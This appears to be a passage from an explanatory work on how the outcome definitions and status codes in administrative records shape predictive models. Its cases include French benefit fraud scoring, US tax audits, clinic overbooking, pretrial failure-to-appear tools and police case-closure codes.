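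Random checks also take a lot of work for the information they produce. CNAF had to check 12,000 files to find about 2,160 examples of what it wanted to predict. Rates for small groups are especially hard to estimate. About 2% of the files, or roughly 240, involved a child who was neither working nor studying. The overpayment rate among them was 36%, plus or minus about six points, which is enough to show that the rate is above average but not to estimate it precisely.

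CNAF used logistic regression, a fairly simple method in which each characteristic multiplies a household's odds of overpayment by a fixed number, called an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2.7 would raise a risk of 18% to about 37%. These are some of the results for the period before France began to fill in claimants' income forms automatically:

| Household | Share with a long, large overpayment | Odds ratio |
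|---|---|---|
| Gets over €250 a month in in-work benefit | 42% | 2.7 |
| Has a child over 19 at home | 32% | 1.5 |
| Has a partner recorded as not working | 29% | 1.3 |
| Has a file managed by a guardian | 6% | 0.3 |
| Earns at least twice the minimum wage | 4% | 0.5 |

CNAF attributes the low risk among people with guardians to the help with paperwork that is part of a guardian's job. It attributes the risk associated with non-working partners to couples forgetting to report a new job. The in-work benefit requires a new declaration every three months, and people are often unsure which income to include. If these explanations are right, the model has largely learned to identify people who have difficult forms to fill in and nobody to help them.

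In 2024, when CNAF was using an older model with the same target, only 7% of the 166,000 model-led checks ended in a finding of fraud, or about 11,600 cases. These made up 26% of all the fraud the agency detected, but treating a high score as a sign of dishonesty would have been wrong for most of the people checked. Without the fraud rate from the random checks, the 7% doesn't show how much better than chance the model is at finding fraud.

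### What a €600 overpayment leaves out

A family that has received €3,000 too little gets the same label as a family that has been paid correctly. Underpayments made up a quarter of the €1.68 billion that CNAF's checks corrected in 2024, so about €420 million was owed to claimants. The model may lead an inspector to some of these underpayments by accident, but its training doesn't reward finding them. Finding underpayments is therefore an omitted payoff, like finding long-term neglect when a model is trained only on injuries.

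CNAF defends its focus on overpayments with an estimate that after two years only 10% of underpayments are still uncorrected, compared with 60% of overpayments. Claimants have good reason to chase money they are owed, so inspectors can do more by looking for overpayments. The agency separately uses its data to encourage people to claim benefits they are missing.

This justifies giving underpayments less weight, but not ignoring them. Waiting 18 months for money may badly hurt a poor family, even if the money eventually arrives. The agency could have trained a second model on underpayments, or used the total size of the error in either direction as the target. Either choice would have required somebody to decide how much a euro owed to a family matters compared with a euro owed by it.

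The six-month condition saves inspectors' time by excluding overpayments that would probably have been corrected without a check. The €600 minimum also keeps them from pursuing trivial sums, but it has a side effect.

Suppose two families are each overpaid by 10% for a year. The family entitled to €300 a month receives €360 too much and is labelled 0, while the family entitled to €900 a month receives €1,080 too much and is labelled 1. Their mistakes are proportionally the same, but only the family that depends more on benefits counts as risky. In CNAF's random sample, 10% of households receiving under €200 a month were in the target group, compared with 33% of those receiving over €1,400. CNAF acknowledges that part of this gap is mechanical. Families with larger payments probably also make more mistakes, because their payments often come from several benefits with different rules.

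Members of CNAF's ethics committee asked what would happen with a different target, such as overpayments of at least €1,000. According to the agency's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), it had looked at descriptive statistics for other thresholds and found none that was clearly better. It had not built models for them because it considered the work disproportionate, so it didn't know how another target would have changed who gets checked. It had, however, studied in some detail the effects of the target it kept.

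### The discrimination case

In the random sample, 31% of single parents had a long overpayment, compared with 18% of all households. Single parents accounted for 27% of these overpayments, which implies that they were about 16% of households. But under the older model, they made up 43% of the highest-scoring 5% and 49% of the highest-scoring 1%. Under the new model, their share of the top 5% is about the same for the period before automatic forms, and 40% for the period after.

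A model can produce these numbers without overestimating single parents' risk. A group with a higher average risk can dominate the highest scores, just as men are only somewhat taller than women on average but make up nearly everyone over 190 centimetres. CNAF expects single parents' share to fall if it checks more households, because inspectors would reach households with lower scores.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and 14 other organisations took the agency to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. They object to the scoring on data protection and discrimination grounds. The claimants, who include ANAS, an association of social workers, argue that scoring every household is disproportionate to the aim of reducing overpayments.

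La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) makes two claims of discrimination. One, of indirect discrimination, concerns the model's results. A study by CNAF's own statisticians found that single mothers, unemployed people, people on low incomes and households with a foreign member were overrepresented in the highest-scoring 5%. CNAF had left gender and nationality out of the model, but other fields can be correlated with them.

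The claim of direct discrimination concerns the model's inputs. French law prohibits treating people worse because of their family situation or economic vulnerability, and the model raises the score for things like having an older child at home or receiving a low-income benefit. CNAF replies that it can't calculate benefits without this information. La Quadrature du Net accepts that using it to calculate a payment harms nobody, but says that using it to choose whom to inspect does harm people. This is a strong point, because the agency collected the number of children to work out an allowance, and needing it for that doesn't establish whether it is a fair reason for a home visit.

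CNAF's main defence is that paying people the right amount is a legitimate aim, and that it has too few staff to check everyone. It used sensitive fields only where benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments. It also points out that any selection method affects some group. Households with no income would face more checks if the agency chose at random, because people with nothing to declare make fewer mistakes than people with small, irregular earnings.

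The two sides also disagree about how much the score matters. CNAF correctly says that the model leads to less than 1% of its checks, but 92% of all its checks are automatic comparisons of data. The model leads to about 6% of the checks that staff carry out and 46% of in-person visits. Under European data protection law, a score can count as an automated decision if what happens next depends heavily on it. The agency says inspectors can depart from the list, and 37% of files scoring at least 0.9 under the older model went a year without a check. But its working group recorded that inspectors checked almost all of the highest-scoring 1%, because the software puts those files at the top of the list.

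CNAF can use its random sample to answer one accusation that Rotterdam couldn't have answered, because the sample shows that single parents do have more long, large overpayments, as CNAF defines them. The sample doesn't answer the objections that this definition makes people who receive more support look riskier, or that there are gentler ways to reduce mistakes. France has used one gentler method since March 2025, sending claimants the forms for two of the most error-prone benefits already filled in with data from employers and other bodies. CNAF (2026) reports that claimants now approve 96% of these forms without asking for changes. The agency can therefore prevent some overpayments without predicting who will be overpaid.

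In October 2025 the Défenseur des droits, France's official rights ombudsman, gave the court an opinion supporting the discrimination claim. La Quadrature du Net (2026) reported that ten more organisations had joined the case by January 2026 and that the court would close the written stage at the end of that month. The group expected a public hearing in the spring and wanted the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The case concerns the agency's refusal to withdraw the older version of the model, but the claimants have also asked the court, as a fallback, to rule against the 2026 version.

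### Whether tax was underreported, or by how much

CNAF's label is also the same for an overpayment of €601 as for one of €20,000. Researchers have measured the effects of this kind of simplification in tax enforcement.

Suppose a tax agency can audit only one of two groups. The first is low-paid workers who claim a credit for a child, and 60% of their returns contain a mistake, averaging $1,500. The second is small business owners, and 30% of their returns understate tax, by an average of $10,000. A model that predicts whether a return is wrong ranks the workers first. A model that predicts how much tax is missing ranks the business owners first, at $3,000 per return against $900. Both models can be accurate, and both can be trained on the same audits.

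The cost of an audit can change the order again. If checking a worker by post costs the agency $100 and auditing a business takes $600 of an examiner's time, the agency recovers $9 per dollar spent on workers and $5 per dollar spent on businesses. An agency that wants the best return on each dollar would go back to auditing the workers, even though each business audit brings in more money after costs.

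Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used American tax records, including random audits from 2010 to 2014, to test how the choice of objective affects who is audited. When they switched from predicting whether a taxpayer had underreported to predicting the amount, audits moved substantially towards people with high incomes, and revenue rose. Taking the cost of audits into account could move audits back towards people with low incomes, whom the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) usually audits by post.

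Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) compared audit rates by race in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so the researchers estimated it from names and places of residence. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The gap arose mainly among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low incomes, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants.

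One possible explanation was that Black claimants underreported more tax. To test this, the researchers trained their own models on the IRS's random audits, which, like CNAF's random checks, avoid the bias in audits chosen by officials. They then simulated different ways of selecting credit claimants for audit. When they used a model to select the claimants with the largest predicted amounts of underreported tax, Black taxpayers did not face higher audit rates than others.

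The racial gap appeared when the researchers changed the model's goal. One of the new goals was to minimise the "no-change rate", the share of audits that end without any adjustment to the tax owed. A low rate seems efficient and spares honest people an audit, but the measure counts finding a $200 mistake the same as finding a $20,000 one. A model trained to minimise it selects returns that are probably wrong by some amount, and in these simulations it selected more Black taxpayers.

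Looking only for wrongly claimed credits, instead of all underreported tax, had a similar effect, as did limiting the number of complicated returns the model could select. Complicated returns often include business income, which Black credit claimants were less likely to report. Limiting these returns saves staff time because they take longer to audit, but it also changes which taxpayers the model can select.

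The simulations show that the choice of what to count was enough to produce a disparity, even without the use of race or biased training data. They don't prove that any single rule caused the disparity in real audits, because the researchers' models were not the IRS's own system. Counting dollars also raised more revenue in the simulations, so the IRS would not have had to give up money to reduce the gap.

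There are still reasons to audit small mistakes. If the IRS never did, more people might become careless with their returns. Congress has also long pressed the agency to reduce wrongful credit payments. An agency could reasonably use some of its audits for these purposes and state openly that it is choosing deterrence or accuracy over revenue.

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the chair of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial research supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. That September he said the agency would substantially reduce the number of postal audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and some other credits. Fewer such audits should reduce the burden on Black claimants, but to change who gets the remaining audits, the agency would also have to change what its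 selection system selects for.

### Reviews and fraud referrals in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions distinguishes between checking a claim and investigating a person for fraud. In 2026 it has been running a live test of a model that selects claims for review in Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low pay. These Targeted Case Reviews are meant to establish whether a claim is correct.

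In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those cases officials had upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. The department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

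The distinction is useful because a review can end with a corrected payment and no accusation, which is the right response to most of the mistakes in CNAF's files. The department's annual estimates, based on a random sample of claims, also separate fraud, claimants' errors and officials' errors. Data of this kind would let the department train a model on incorrect claims without calling them fraud, and then test how often the claims the model selects are fraudulent.

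However, the reply lists these reviews among the department's measures against fraud, alongside up to 3,000 extra counter-fraud staff and new legal powers. A claimant who gets a request for documents may not see much difference. The figures that Spencer asked for would also be useful. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that an internal assessment of an earlier machine-learning system for vetting Universal Credit claims had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the system selected.

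The word "directly" allows for a model starting a process that ends in a fraud investigation. Suppose a woman's son moves out and she forgets to report it. The model selects her claim because it resembles other incorrect claims. A member of staff reviews it, finds the overpayment, suspects that she deliberately failed to report the change, and refers her to the fraud team. The department's answer to Parliament would still be accurate, because a person made the referral.

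## Missed appointments, missed court dates and closed cases

A benefits office can record that a woman didn't report her son's move, but its database probably has no field to show that she forgot. Clinics, courts and police forces have the same problem with status codes, which record where a case stands in an agency's workflow. When a receptionist marks a patient as a no-show, staff know to free the room and send out a new appointment. The receptionist doesn't need to find out why the patient didn't come. Staff also use "failed to appear" and "closed" to determine what to do next. A model trained on such a code predicts whether a case will reach a certain stage, regardless of the reason.

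### What a no-show code contains

Suppose five patients miss appointments at a clinic on the same day. One has flu, and another's bus didn't come. The clinic posted the third patient's appointment letter late, so it arrives the next day. The fourth cancelled by phone last week, but the receptionist forgot to record it. The fifth decided not to go. All five get the same code, although two of them get it because of the clinic's mistakes. If the clinic often posts letters to one housing estate late, a model trained on these codes will predict that people who live there are more likely to miss appointments.

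Some definitions of a no-show also include people who told the clinic they weren't coming. *Online Advance Admission Scheduling for Services with Customer Preferences* (2018) counts any appointment cancelled two days or less beforehand as a no-show. This makes sense for planning, because a clinic may not be able to fill a slot at such short notice. But it puts a patient who rings on Monday to cancel Wednesday's appointment in the same category as one who never rings.

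Clinics often respond to no-shows by overbooking, or giving the same slot to more than one patient. For this purpose the reason for an absence hardly matters, since the doctor is idle either way. *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023) points out that overbooking lets other patients get care sooner but doesn't help the patient who missed the appointment. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes simulation studies in which prediction-based overbooking policies outperformed random double-booking and uniform overbooking rates.

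When a prediction is wrong, patients may have to wait. Suppose a clinic books two people into one slot, and each has a 40% chance of not coming. There is a 48% chance that exactly one comes, as the clinic wants, a 16% chance that neither does, and a 36% chance that both do. A patient who comes has a 60% chance of having to share the slot. Patients with low no-show scores get a slot to themselves, so the people who wait are those with high scores who came anyway.

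Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied how overbooking based on predicted no-show risk affects racial differences in waiting. The usual scheduling software is designed to minimise a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. As Samorani explains in *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, if the patients with the highest no-show risk belong to one demographic group, that group gets a disproportionate share of the overbooked slots. Black patients can wait 30% longer than others, according to *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

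The researchers kept the no-show predictions but changed the scheduler's objective to also reduce racial disparity. According to the abstract quoted in The Living Library's *Overbooked and Overlooked*, this eliminated the disparity on both simulated and real data with no significant increase in scheduling cost. The original objective added up everyone's waiting time regardless of who was waiting, so it did not penalize racial disparity.

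A clinic could also use the same scores to offer help, such as a reminder, a lift or an evening appointment. The right help depends on why the patient misses appointments. A reminder may be enough for a patient who forgets, but it won't help one who can't afford the bus. A model trained on a single no-show code can't distinguish between these patients, so the clinic would have to record reasons separately or ask patients what they need.

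### What "failure to appear" measures

American judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial often talk about "flight risk". Many courts give them a score from a pretrial risk tool, but when Gouldin reviewed these tools in *Defining Flight Risk* (2018), none of them measured flight. They predicted "failure to appear", a code that covers every missed court date. Gouldin proposes dividing these absences into three groups:

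| Kind of absence | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| True flight | A man with savings leaves the state | Travel restrictions, electronic monitoring or, in extreme cases, jail |
| Local absconding | A woman hides at a friend's flat across town | Closer supervision |
| Low-cost nonappearance | A man forgets the date or can't miss a shift | A reminder or a more convenient date |

Most absences are short. In 2009 data on people charged with felonies and released before trial, 17% missed at least one court date, but only 3% were still missing a year later. The statistics counted anyone absent for a year as a fugitive, including people who had never left town and whom the police might not have looked for.

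Combining the three groups can rank defendants in the wrong order of flight risk. Gouldin notes that fleeing usually takes money, while poorer defendants may miss court because they lack transport or childcare. Suppose a rich defendant has an 8% chance of fleeing and a 2% chance of missing court for some other reason, while the figures for a poor defendant are 1% and 29%. A tool that predicts absence for any reason would score the poor defendant at 30% and the rich one at 10%. A judge who reads these scores as flight risk would jail the poor defendant, even though the rich one is more likely to flee.

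The code also depends on how a court keeps its records. Some courts log a failure to appear immediately. Others telephone the family and offer another chance, then log the failure only if the judge issues a warrant. These differences carry over into later scores. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool developed by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, scores the risk of nonappearance as follows:

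| On the defendant's record | Points |
|---|---|
| A pending charge | 1 |
| A previous conviction | 1 |
| A failure to appear more than two years ago | 1 |
| One failure to appear in the past two years | 2 |
| Two or more in the past two years | 4 |

Past absences can supply five of the seven possible points. If two men oversleep on the day of a hearing, one court may record an absence at 9 a.m., while the other calls the defendant and sees him at 2 p.m. If police arrest both men again a year later, only the man with the recorded absence starts with two points.

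Courts can also cause absences. Gouldin cites evidence that more people miss court when cases are delayed, and that more attend when courts open in the evening or at weekends. In one study, courts resolved over half of the failures to appear by postponing the case for a week and telling the person the new date.

Gouldin suggests that tool developers use the broad code partly because it takes little effort to record, since in some courts logging an absence is like taking attendance. A broad outcome is also easier to predict than flight, so developers can claim higher success rates, as they can when they count any rearrest instead of only violent rearrest. *Court Nonappearance and New Case Filings*, a US government page from the National Institute of Corrections, now calls the term "dated and overly broad".

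### How many absences could a reminder prevent?

A court can learn something about why people missed past hearings by changing one thing and seeing whether attendance changes. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah did this in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), a study of New Yorkers whom police had summoned to court for minor offences such as drinking in public. The old summons form had the person's height, weight and hair colour near the top and the court date near the bottom. The warning that missing court would lead to an arrest warrant appeared only on the back. The researchers helped the city design a new form with the date and place at the top and the warning on the front.

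Police officers switched to the new form when they finished their old pads or when a supervisor handed out new ones. The researchers could therefore compare people who got an officer's last old forms with those who got the same officer's first new ones. The share who missed court fell from 47% to 40.8%, so the old form's layout had caused roughly one in eight of the absences.

In the second experiment, 23,243 people who had received the new form and given police a phone number were randomly assigned to get text messages or none. Three texts in the week before the hearing cut missed court dates from 37.9% to 29.9%. Messages that mentioned the warrant worked better than those that only helped people plan, so some people may have changed their minds about skipping court. But the planning messages, which mentioned no penalty, still cut absences by six percentage points.

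Laboratory tests also suggest that many people never took in the date. Fishbane and colleagues asked New Yorkers to imagine receiving a summons, gave them a short unrelated task and then asked when they were due in court. Only 19% of those shown the old form remembered, compared with 38% of those shown the new one.

These results give a minimum, but no maximum, for the share of absences that were preventable. The 29.9% who still missed court after the texts could include both people who couldn't get time off work and people who were avoiding the judge. Only about 11% of those summoned had given a phone number, and they were already somewhat more likely to attend.

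The effect seems to have been larger among the poor. In an exploratory analysis, texts reduced missed dates by 12.5 percentage points in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods and by 6.4 points elsewhere. Overall, people summoned from the poorest neighbourhoods missed court 53% of the time, and those from the wealthiest 37%. A model trained on such records would use poverty to predict absence, even though a few texts could remove part of the difference.

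Police don't usually arrest people for these minor offences, so people charged with them rarely get a pretrial risk score. In *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) tested text message reminders on people facing more serious charges, including felonies. They randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, to get reminders or not. Judges issued warrants over a missed first court date for 12.1% of clients without reminders and 9.7% of those with them. The share jailed over a missed date was 6.2% without reminders and 4.8% with them.

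Warrants are an imperfect measure of absence, because judges can excuse people who have a good reason, such as being ill with COVID. Some reminders also never reached the right person. Of the 107 clients who opted out of the texts, 57 did so because the office had the wrong number. Among earlier trials of text reminders, two found large, statistically significant reductions in missed dates. Two others found smaller reductions, and a small trial found slightly more warrants among people who got texts, but these three results could have been due to chance.

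The experiments mean that an old "failure to appear" may be of little use to a risk tool in predicting whether someone will appear in a court that sends reminders. They also change how a court should respond to a high score, because reminders cost far less than detention. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues put the cost of reminders at about 60 cents per defendant per case, while Gouldin cites an average of about $19,000 for detaining a defendant before trial.

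Many people outside the courts assume that missing court is deliberate. When Fishbane and colleagues asked members of the public how to reduce missed court dates, 43% preferred reminders or clearer paperwork to bigger penalties, compared with an average of 65% for other lapses, such as missed medical appointments and unpaid bills. Among the judges, prosecutors and other professionals they surveyed, 89% preferred reminders or clearer paperwork for court dates.

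### Closed for lack of staff

Police may close an assault case because they have charged the attacker, because the victim no longer wants a prosecution, because the victim has moved and doesn't answer the phone, or because no detective is free. Only the first reason means the case is solved, and a code list can keep all four separate, but an analyst who reduces the codes to "solved" and "unsolved" combines the last three.

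In February 2024, Houston's police department discovered that officers had suspended 264,371 incident reports under the code "SL", for lack of personnel (Houston Police Department, *Use of the SL Code*, 2024). More than 4,000 of them concerned sexual assaults on adults. Houston had introduced codes in 2016 to record why each case was dropped, but officers began to use SL to justify dropping cases, according to ABC News' *Houston Police trying to contact victims*. Once lack of staff was on the list, it became an acceptable reason to drop even cases of violent crime.

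The department had warnings about the SL code. Houston Landing's *A leadership fail* reports that internal auditors found it on a third of the sex crime division's cases from the first half of 2016. An independent committee later found that divisions suspended cases in very different ways (City of Houston, *SL Code Review Committee Final Report*). A model trained to predict which Houston cases get suspended would therefore partly learn which division received each case and how many detectives that division had.

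By April 2024, officers had reviewed all 4,017 sexual assault reports. They had cleared, suspended or inactivated 3,462 of them, mostly because there were no further leads, according to the City of Houston's *Police Chief Finner Provides Latest Update on Suspended Incident Reports Review* (2024). Some of these cases may have had leads when victims first reported them, but witnesses can move away and shops can delete their camera footage while a case is closed for lack of staff. The old code made the neglected reports easy to find. If officers had marked them all "suspended, no leads", the department might never have known which ones to reopen.

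### How past closures become a rule

Some British police forces use the results of past cases to decide which new cases to close. Since January 2018, Kent Police has used the Evidence-Based Investigative Tool, or EBIT, for minor assaults and public order offences, excluding domestic abuse and hate crimes. McFadzien, Pughsley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT)*, describe how they built it. They compared 482 cases from 2016 that ended in a "detection", such as a charge, a caution or an on-the-spot penalty, with 522 that police had filed with no further action. They looked for evidence available at the end of the first inquiries that distinguished the two groups.

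The final model has eight factors. Each multiplies the odds of a detection:

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| The police have a named suspect | 32 |
| The victim supports a prosecution | 11 |
| Forensic evidence | 6.7 |
| Evidence from a police officer | 4.1 |
| CCTV | 2.0 |
| A link to other cases | 1.9 |
| A cooperative witness | 1.5 |
| A report made more than 28 days later | 0.2 |

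Staff answer questions about these factors, and the software works out a score between 0 and 1. It recommends further investigation for cases above 0.5. If a woman promptly reports that a man she can name has shoved her, and she supports a prosecution, the score is 0.67. If she is too frightened to support one, the score falls to 0.16. CCTV and a cooperative witness would raise it only to 0.35.

A low score doesn't close a case automatically. Staff must also answer questions about the public interest, such as whether the same suspect has hurt the victim before, and some answers send the case to a supervisor. The developers left out the victim's drinking and who had reported the crime. Both seemed to help predict detections, but treating people differently on those grounds would have seemed unfair.

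The scores aren't probabilities, because nearly half of the training cases were detected, compared with about 12% of all such cases in Kent that year. With an adjustment for this difference, a score of 0.5 means about a one in eight chance of detection.

McFadzien and colleagues tested the model on 931 other cases from 2016. It selected 289 for investigation. Police had solved 39% of these, compared with about 15% of the whole sample. They report a false negative rate of 3%, because the model would have closed 26 solved cases out of the 931 cases tested. But police had solved only 139 of the 931, so the model would have closed 19% of the solved cases.

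The results in real use were much worse. In the first six months, the tool selected 3,427 cases, and police detected 175 of them, or about 5%. High-scoring cases still did better than low-scoring ones, so the ranking partly held up. The reason for the drop isn't clear. Experienced detectives had coded much of the evidence in the training files, while control-room staff answered the questions in live cases and may have been readier to say yes. Kent may also have been pursuing fewer charges than in 2016.

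The label "filed with no further action" covers both cases that nobody could have solved and cases that a determined officer could have. The model is therefore trained to predict which cases Kent's police solved with the effort they made in 2016. Victims who distrust the police may be less willing to support a prosecution, so the tool may tend to close their cases. Those closed cases will probably stay unsolved, and training on them would create a feedback loop.

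One way to check is to investigate some low-scoring cases anyway. *Hold them or fold them* (McFadzien and Sherman, 2021) uses a randomised experiment to demonstrate a way to limit the number of wrongly closed cases. Other forces need such checks too. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *Research and Consultancy* page lists similar algorithms for Dyfed-Powys, West Yorkshire, and Avon and Somerset.

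### When staff have a reason to change the code

The codes become less reliable when they affect people's careers. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more an indicator matters in decisions, the more pressure people face to corrupt it and the more it distorts the work it was meant to measure. It is closely related to Goodhart's law.

In 2014 the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMIC, examined over 8,000 reports of crime and found that forces had failed to record 19% of them as crimes, equivalent to more than 800,000 a year (HMIC, *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*). The figure was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. Inspectors also checked 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and found 664 of them wrong, including over 200 that concerned rapes (Russell Webster, *Over 800,000 crimes per year go unrecorded*).

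Police failed to record some crimes because of carelessness or confusion about the rules. The inspectorate rejected claims that officers were under pressure to manipulate figures, but in its survey, 39% of staff who decided whether to record crimes reported performance and other pressures, according to Public Sector Executive. James Patrick, a Metropolitan Police officer, had said that massaging the figures was common knowledge in every force. After his claims, the UK Statistics Authority ruled that recorded crime no longer met the standard for official statistics (The Week, *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog*).

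Better recording can lower a police force's detection rate, which gives a chief judged on that rate a reason to prefer the old way of recording. McFadzien and colleagues write that recorded assaults and public order offences doubled over about five years, mainly because of changes to the recording rules, while the number of detections barely changed. If a force solves 1,000 of 5,000 recorded assaults, then starts recording 10,000 and still solves 1,000, its detection rate falls from 20% to 10% without any change in how well it investigates.

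In the United States, police can improve their clearance rate without making an arrest. The FBI lets them clear a case by "exceptional means" if it passes four tests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed Rape Clearance Rates* lists these tests. Police must know who the offender is, have enough evidence for an arrest, know exactly where the offender is, and have a reason outside their control for not making the arrest, such as the suspect having died or the victim not wanting to go on with the case.

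Reporters from ProPublica, Newsy and Reveal collected records of more than 70,000 rape cases from over 60 police agencies. Nearly half the agencies cleared more rapes in 2016 by exceptional means than by arrest, according to ProPublica's *When It Comes to Rape, Just Because a Case Is Cleared*. Baltimore County reported clearing 70% of its rape cases but made arrests in only about 30%. In Austin, Texas, the figures were 51% and 17% (Scripps, 2018).

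Many of these clearances may have followed the rules, since victims often withdraw. But Baltimore County police never interviewed a man accused of having sex with a 13-year-old girl before they cleared the case. When reporters asked about it, the department said it had never had enough evidence for an arrest, so the clearance was improper. About a month after the department closed the case, police in Wisconsin arrested the man in a case involving a 16-year-old girl. He pleaded not guilty.

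Elizabeth Donegan, a sergeant who supervised Austin's sex crimes unit for nine years, gave the clearest account of pressure. Donegan told the reporters that a commander twice gave instructions to change the codes on suspended cases because Austin was below the national average for exceptional clearances. Donegan refused, and moved to another unit in 2011. The following year, the share of rapes cleared by exceptional means rose by more than half. The department said it had found cases wrongly coded as suspended, and the police chief called the dispute with Donegan a difference of opinion. On either account, a model trained on these records would treat a change in coding as a large improvement in how well Austin solved rapes in 2012.

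Federal statistics often don't show whether a case was cleared by arrest or by exceptional means. At the time of the investigation, more than 60% of agencies still reported through an older FBI system that combined the two. The newer system separates them but doesn't collect "unfounded" cases, which police have dismissed as false or baseless. The FBI's published data show these as zero instead of missing. Prince William County, Virginia, therefore appeared to have no unfounded rape cases in 2016, but its internal records showed that nearly 40% were unfounded.

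A model that predicts clearance can rank cases in the opposite order from the one an agency wants. Suppose a department knows the suspect in 200 rape cases. In 100 of them the victim keeps cooperating, and police make 50 arrests. In the other 100 the victim withdraws, and police make 10 arrests and clear 70 cases by exceptional means. A model trained on clearances would rate the second group as easier to solve, at 80% against 50%, while one trained on arrests would rate it as much harder, at 10% against 50%. If the department used the clearance model to assign detectives to the most solvable cases, it would take them away from victims who still wanted an investigation.

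## How old database designs hide specification errors

Police in Austin seemed to get better at solving rapes after staff changed how they used a code. A field's meaning can also change while everybody fills it in correctly, such as when someone revises a list of diagnoses, rewrites a benefit's rules or leaves a euro limit unchanged while prices rise. Engineers use the term schema drift when someone changes a database's design and the programs that read it don't allow for the change. The column usually keeps its name and still holds permitted values, so the program that feeds the model runs without an error message.

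### New categories under old names

Allegheny County's child welfare screening tool had this problem within about two years. Its first version, which the county used from August 2016 to November 2018, drew on behavioural health records, which cover treatment for mental illness and addiction. By the time the developers built the second version, the diagnostic categories reaching the tool no longer matched those in its training data. Vaithianathan and colleagues lacked the information to convert one set into the other, so they dropped most of the behavioural health fields. They also dropped all the public benefits records, such as those for food assistance, because those had changed too.

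Suppose an old code list used "severe" for patients who had stayed in hospital, and 10% of their children later went into foster care. A new list uses "severe" for anyone who takes two or more medicines, and 3% of their children do. A model trained on records that used the old list would treat a mother who takes two medicines as if she had been in hospital. The program would keep running, since "severe" is a valid entry on both lists.

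The remaining behavioural health fields show only whether a person has ever used a service and how many days ago they last did. These fields are much cruder, though new diagnostic categories can't easily disrupt them. A father who saw a counsellor after a bereavement can get the same entries as one with a long history of psychosis. The old version probably produced some scores from mismatched categories before the county replaced it.

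These fields were inputs. A faulty input makes a model less accurate, whereas recoding the label changes what the model is trained to predict. The tool predicts out-of-home placements, so if the county began to record two weeks at a grandmother's house as a placement, the next version would be trained partly to predict which children have a grandmother nearby.

### One incident, several crimes

For decades, American police forces sent the FBI monthly crime totals under the hierarchy rule, which counted only the most serious crime in each incident, with a few exceptions such as arson. If a man broke into a house, badly beat the owner and drove off in the owner's car, police counted one aggravated assault but no burglary or car theft. In January 2021 the FBI switched fully to an incident-based system, in which police can list up to ten offences per incident, so they would now record all three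 crimes.

Suppose one district has 100 burglaries a year, and 20 of them also involve a robbery or a serious assault. Another district has 90 burglaries, and only two of them do. Under the hierarchy rule, the first district reports 80 burglaries and the second 88. A model trained on those totals would rank the second district higher for burglary because more of the first district's burglaries involved violence. An analyst who put the years before and after 2021 in one column would also see recorded burglaries in the first district rise by 25%, even if the actual number had not changed.

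Most incidents involve only one offence, so the effect on a whole city's total is usually small. The rule applied only to the data police sent to the FBI. A force's own database may list every offence, and a model trained on such a database would avoid the problem.

The switch also left gaps in the data, because many police forces, including those of New York and Los Angeles, weren't ready for the new system and sent the FBI no figures for 2021. The FBI accepted old-style totals again for 2022. A program that simply adds up the offences in each city would show zero crime for 2021 in the cities that sent no figures.

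### Laws and prices move while the model stands still

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, built a risk model in 2018 from data covering October 2015 to March 2017, and local offices used it from late 2019 to the end of 2025. By then its newest training data were almost nine years old. The government had meanwhile reformed the in-work benefit in 2019 and housing aid in 2021, and in March 2025 it began to fill in many claimants' income forms automatically. The model still flagged the kinds of households that tended to be overpaid under the older rules.

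The model's target was an overpayment of at least €600 over at least six months, and that threshold didn't rise with prices. Suppose, for illustration, that benefits rose by 15% between the training period and 2025. Before the increase, a family entitled to €450 a month and overpaid by 10% for a year would have received €540 too much, which is below the threshold. After the increase, the same family making the same mistake would receive €621 too much and count as a target.

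If benefits rise by a share r, a fixed limit of €600 is equivalent to 600/(1 + r) at the old benefit levels. With a 15% rise, that is about €522. If 100 households had long overpayments spread evenly between zero and €2,000 at the old levels, the target group would include 70 of them before the rise and 74 after it. The four added households would have the smallest overpayments in the group. CNAF kept the €600 limit for its 2026 model and acknowledges that the target now covers more people than before.

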